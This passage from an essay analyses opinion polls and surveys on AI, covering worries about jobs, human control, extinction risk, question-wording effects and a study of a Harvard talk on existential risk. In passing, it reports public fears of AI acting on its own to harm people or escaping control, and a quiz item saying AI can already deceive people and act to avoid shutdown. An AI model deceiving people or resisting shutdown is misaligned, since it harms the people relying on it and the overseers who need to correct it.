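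Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart over the same months. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. By then the heads of some AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had opposed it, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Some Republicans may have adopted his view, but two polls by different organisations can't show this.

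Pew has also asked for years whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the results from 3,488 adults in June 2026. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in the three years since, while AI has gone from writing passable essays to winning gold medals in mathematics.

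People seem to have reacted strongly to the arrival of chatbots and much less to what AI learned to do afterwards. This may be reasonable, since the question is about daily life, where most people have little use for an AI that can solve Olympiad problems. Although the overall level of concern has been steady, since 2023 it has risen from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fallen from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

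### Jobs, control and a world nobody would recognise

Polls provide the most evidence about worry over jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%, which may help explain why they have become more concerned overall. When Gallup asked about the next ten years, 79% expected fewer jobs.

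Worry about control is nearly as widespread. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

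These polls are about AI in general. The most detailed poll on superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for which a polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. It defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Respondents read that companies intended to build it, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated possible reasons for not developing it. The table shows the share who called each one a good reason, among all respondents and among those with the highest and lowest scores on a quiz about what AI can do.

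| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | Everyone | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 50% |

The last row is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring fear of an unrecognisable world. Low scorers gave almost the same answer to everything, which suggests that many of them weren't weighing the reasons separately. High scorers did distinguish between the reasons and were clearly less worried about transformation than about extinction or control. But a respondent who objected to "transformation of human society and values" might have been thinking of something quite easy to foresee, such as the decline of religion or marriage.

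In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI's effects on society were unpredictable, and also among those who thought AI was risky. But the study analyzed each belief separately, so it can't show whether people want caution because they don't know what will happen or because they expect harm.

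People can also find an unimaginable future attractive. In the YouGov poll, 65% agreed with a statement adapted from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things "that we cannot even imagine today".

No survey isolates the worry about a world people would not recognise, and researchers have largely ignored public attitudes to very advanced AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found artificial general intelligence almost absent from them. A pollster could isolate the worry by asking people whether they would welcome a future in which humans stay in charge and nobody is poor, but daily life would make no sense to anyone now alive.

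### The same fear at 66%, 37% and 22%

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. Two-thirds told the Future of Life Institute's pollsters that potential extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. In a YouGov poll from March 2025, 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 22% agreed and half disagreed with a statement taken from Yudkowsky that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die.

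One person could give all three answers behind these numbers without contradiction. Extinction can be a good reason for caution even if it is unlikely, and many people who worry about it don't think it is certain. But a campaigner who quotes 66% and a company that quotes 22% will give their audiences very different ideas of what the public thinks.

Poll results also depend on whether people are offered a middle answer. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In 2026, 52% chose this answer and only 9% said AI does more good. In a Quinnipiac poll in April 2025, 44% expected more harm, 38% expected more good, and only 18% gave any other reply.

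The Future of Life Institute has a stake in its survey's results, since it campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023. Its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), stresses that 64% of adults think superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be developed, while 5% want it as quickly as possible. The gap is so wide that fairer wording would be unlikely to change which view is more common. The finding that better-informed people worry more is less reliable. Respondents got credit on the knowledge quiz for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were worried about control were more likely to score as well informed.

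Respondents to that poll also supported incompatible policies. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular option, so some must have supported both. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that most Americans thought it at least somewhat important for the US to lead the world in AI, although most also say that AI is moving too fast. These two views are compatible if everyone slows down and the US stays ahead, but politicians can cite only the one that suits them.

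Experts are sensitive to wording as well. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Other researchers, asked about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control" advanced AI, gave a median of 10%, even though this narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Mentioning control probably brought a specific scenario to mind, which people find easier to believe than a general category of outcomes.

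Experts are still much more optimistic than the public. When Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may know something the public doesn't, but people who think a technology will do great harm are also less likely to make a career of it.

### An evening at Harvard

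A March 2026 study examined how one public event affected people's estimates of existential risk from AI. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book with Yudkowsky, then took questions from the audience and from Greg Kestin, a physicist there who put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), by Kestin and Soares, covers the 89 of about 180 attendees who completed surveys both before and after. The surveys used the 2023 question about extinction or disempowerment, but asked respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

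The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, so moving up one range was enough to produce that jump. Newcomers changed their estimates the most.

| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
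| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started with about the same estimates. If the explanation were that people who already knew the arguments had nothing left to learn from them, those people should have started higher than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect of one evening's arguments wears off, or people who read more about the subject also come across the counterarguments. Kestin and Soares didn't question anyone again weeks later, so we can't tell from their study which explanation is right.

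The audience wasn't typical either. People had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and their estimates before it started were ten times the median of the AI researchers in 2023. Some may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer, although the polling was anonymous. The study also measured how persuasive the speaker was, and the speaker was one of its two authors. The paper discusses most of these problems, but not the last.

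### Evidence and temperament

Evidence explains some of the changes in opinion over time. Concern jumped when chatbots arrived, and young adults grew more worried as they came to expect fewer jobs. Evidence explains much less of the disagreement among people who have the same evidence. In 1998 people's views depended mostly on what they already believed about technology, minds and markets, because they had so little else to go on. People have less reason to rely on those beliefs in 2026, when they can look at what AI agents have done. But nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so people still have to reason about it from whatever they think it most resembles.

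Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology made no difference to whether people preferred safety or innovation. Temperament probably matters more than ideology, because people differ so much in their tolerance of uncertainty, but these polls didn't measure it.

People who accept that superintelligence could kill everyone differ in how they feel about it. A forum post called *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?* quotes the writer Sam Harris, who said in 2017 that he was "freaked out by my inability to marshal the appropriate emotional response". The post compares the arguments to a gas leak with no smell and calls for a description as frightening as a lion running at you. According to the post, people who talk about losing their jobs to AI sound sad or angry, as one would expect, while people who discuss extinction often sound as if they were discussing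 software.

Some replies offered more vivid pictures, such as a dead planet with every trace of its history stripped away. Another commenter didn't want a vivid picture, and was happy to keep some intellectual distance if the appropriate response was to become depressed. The commenter suspected that many other people were doing the same without admitting it.
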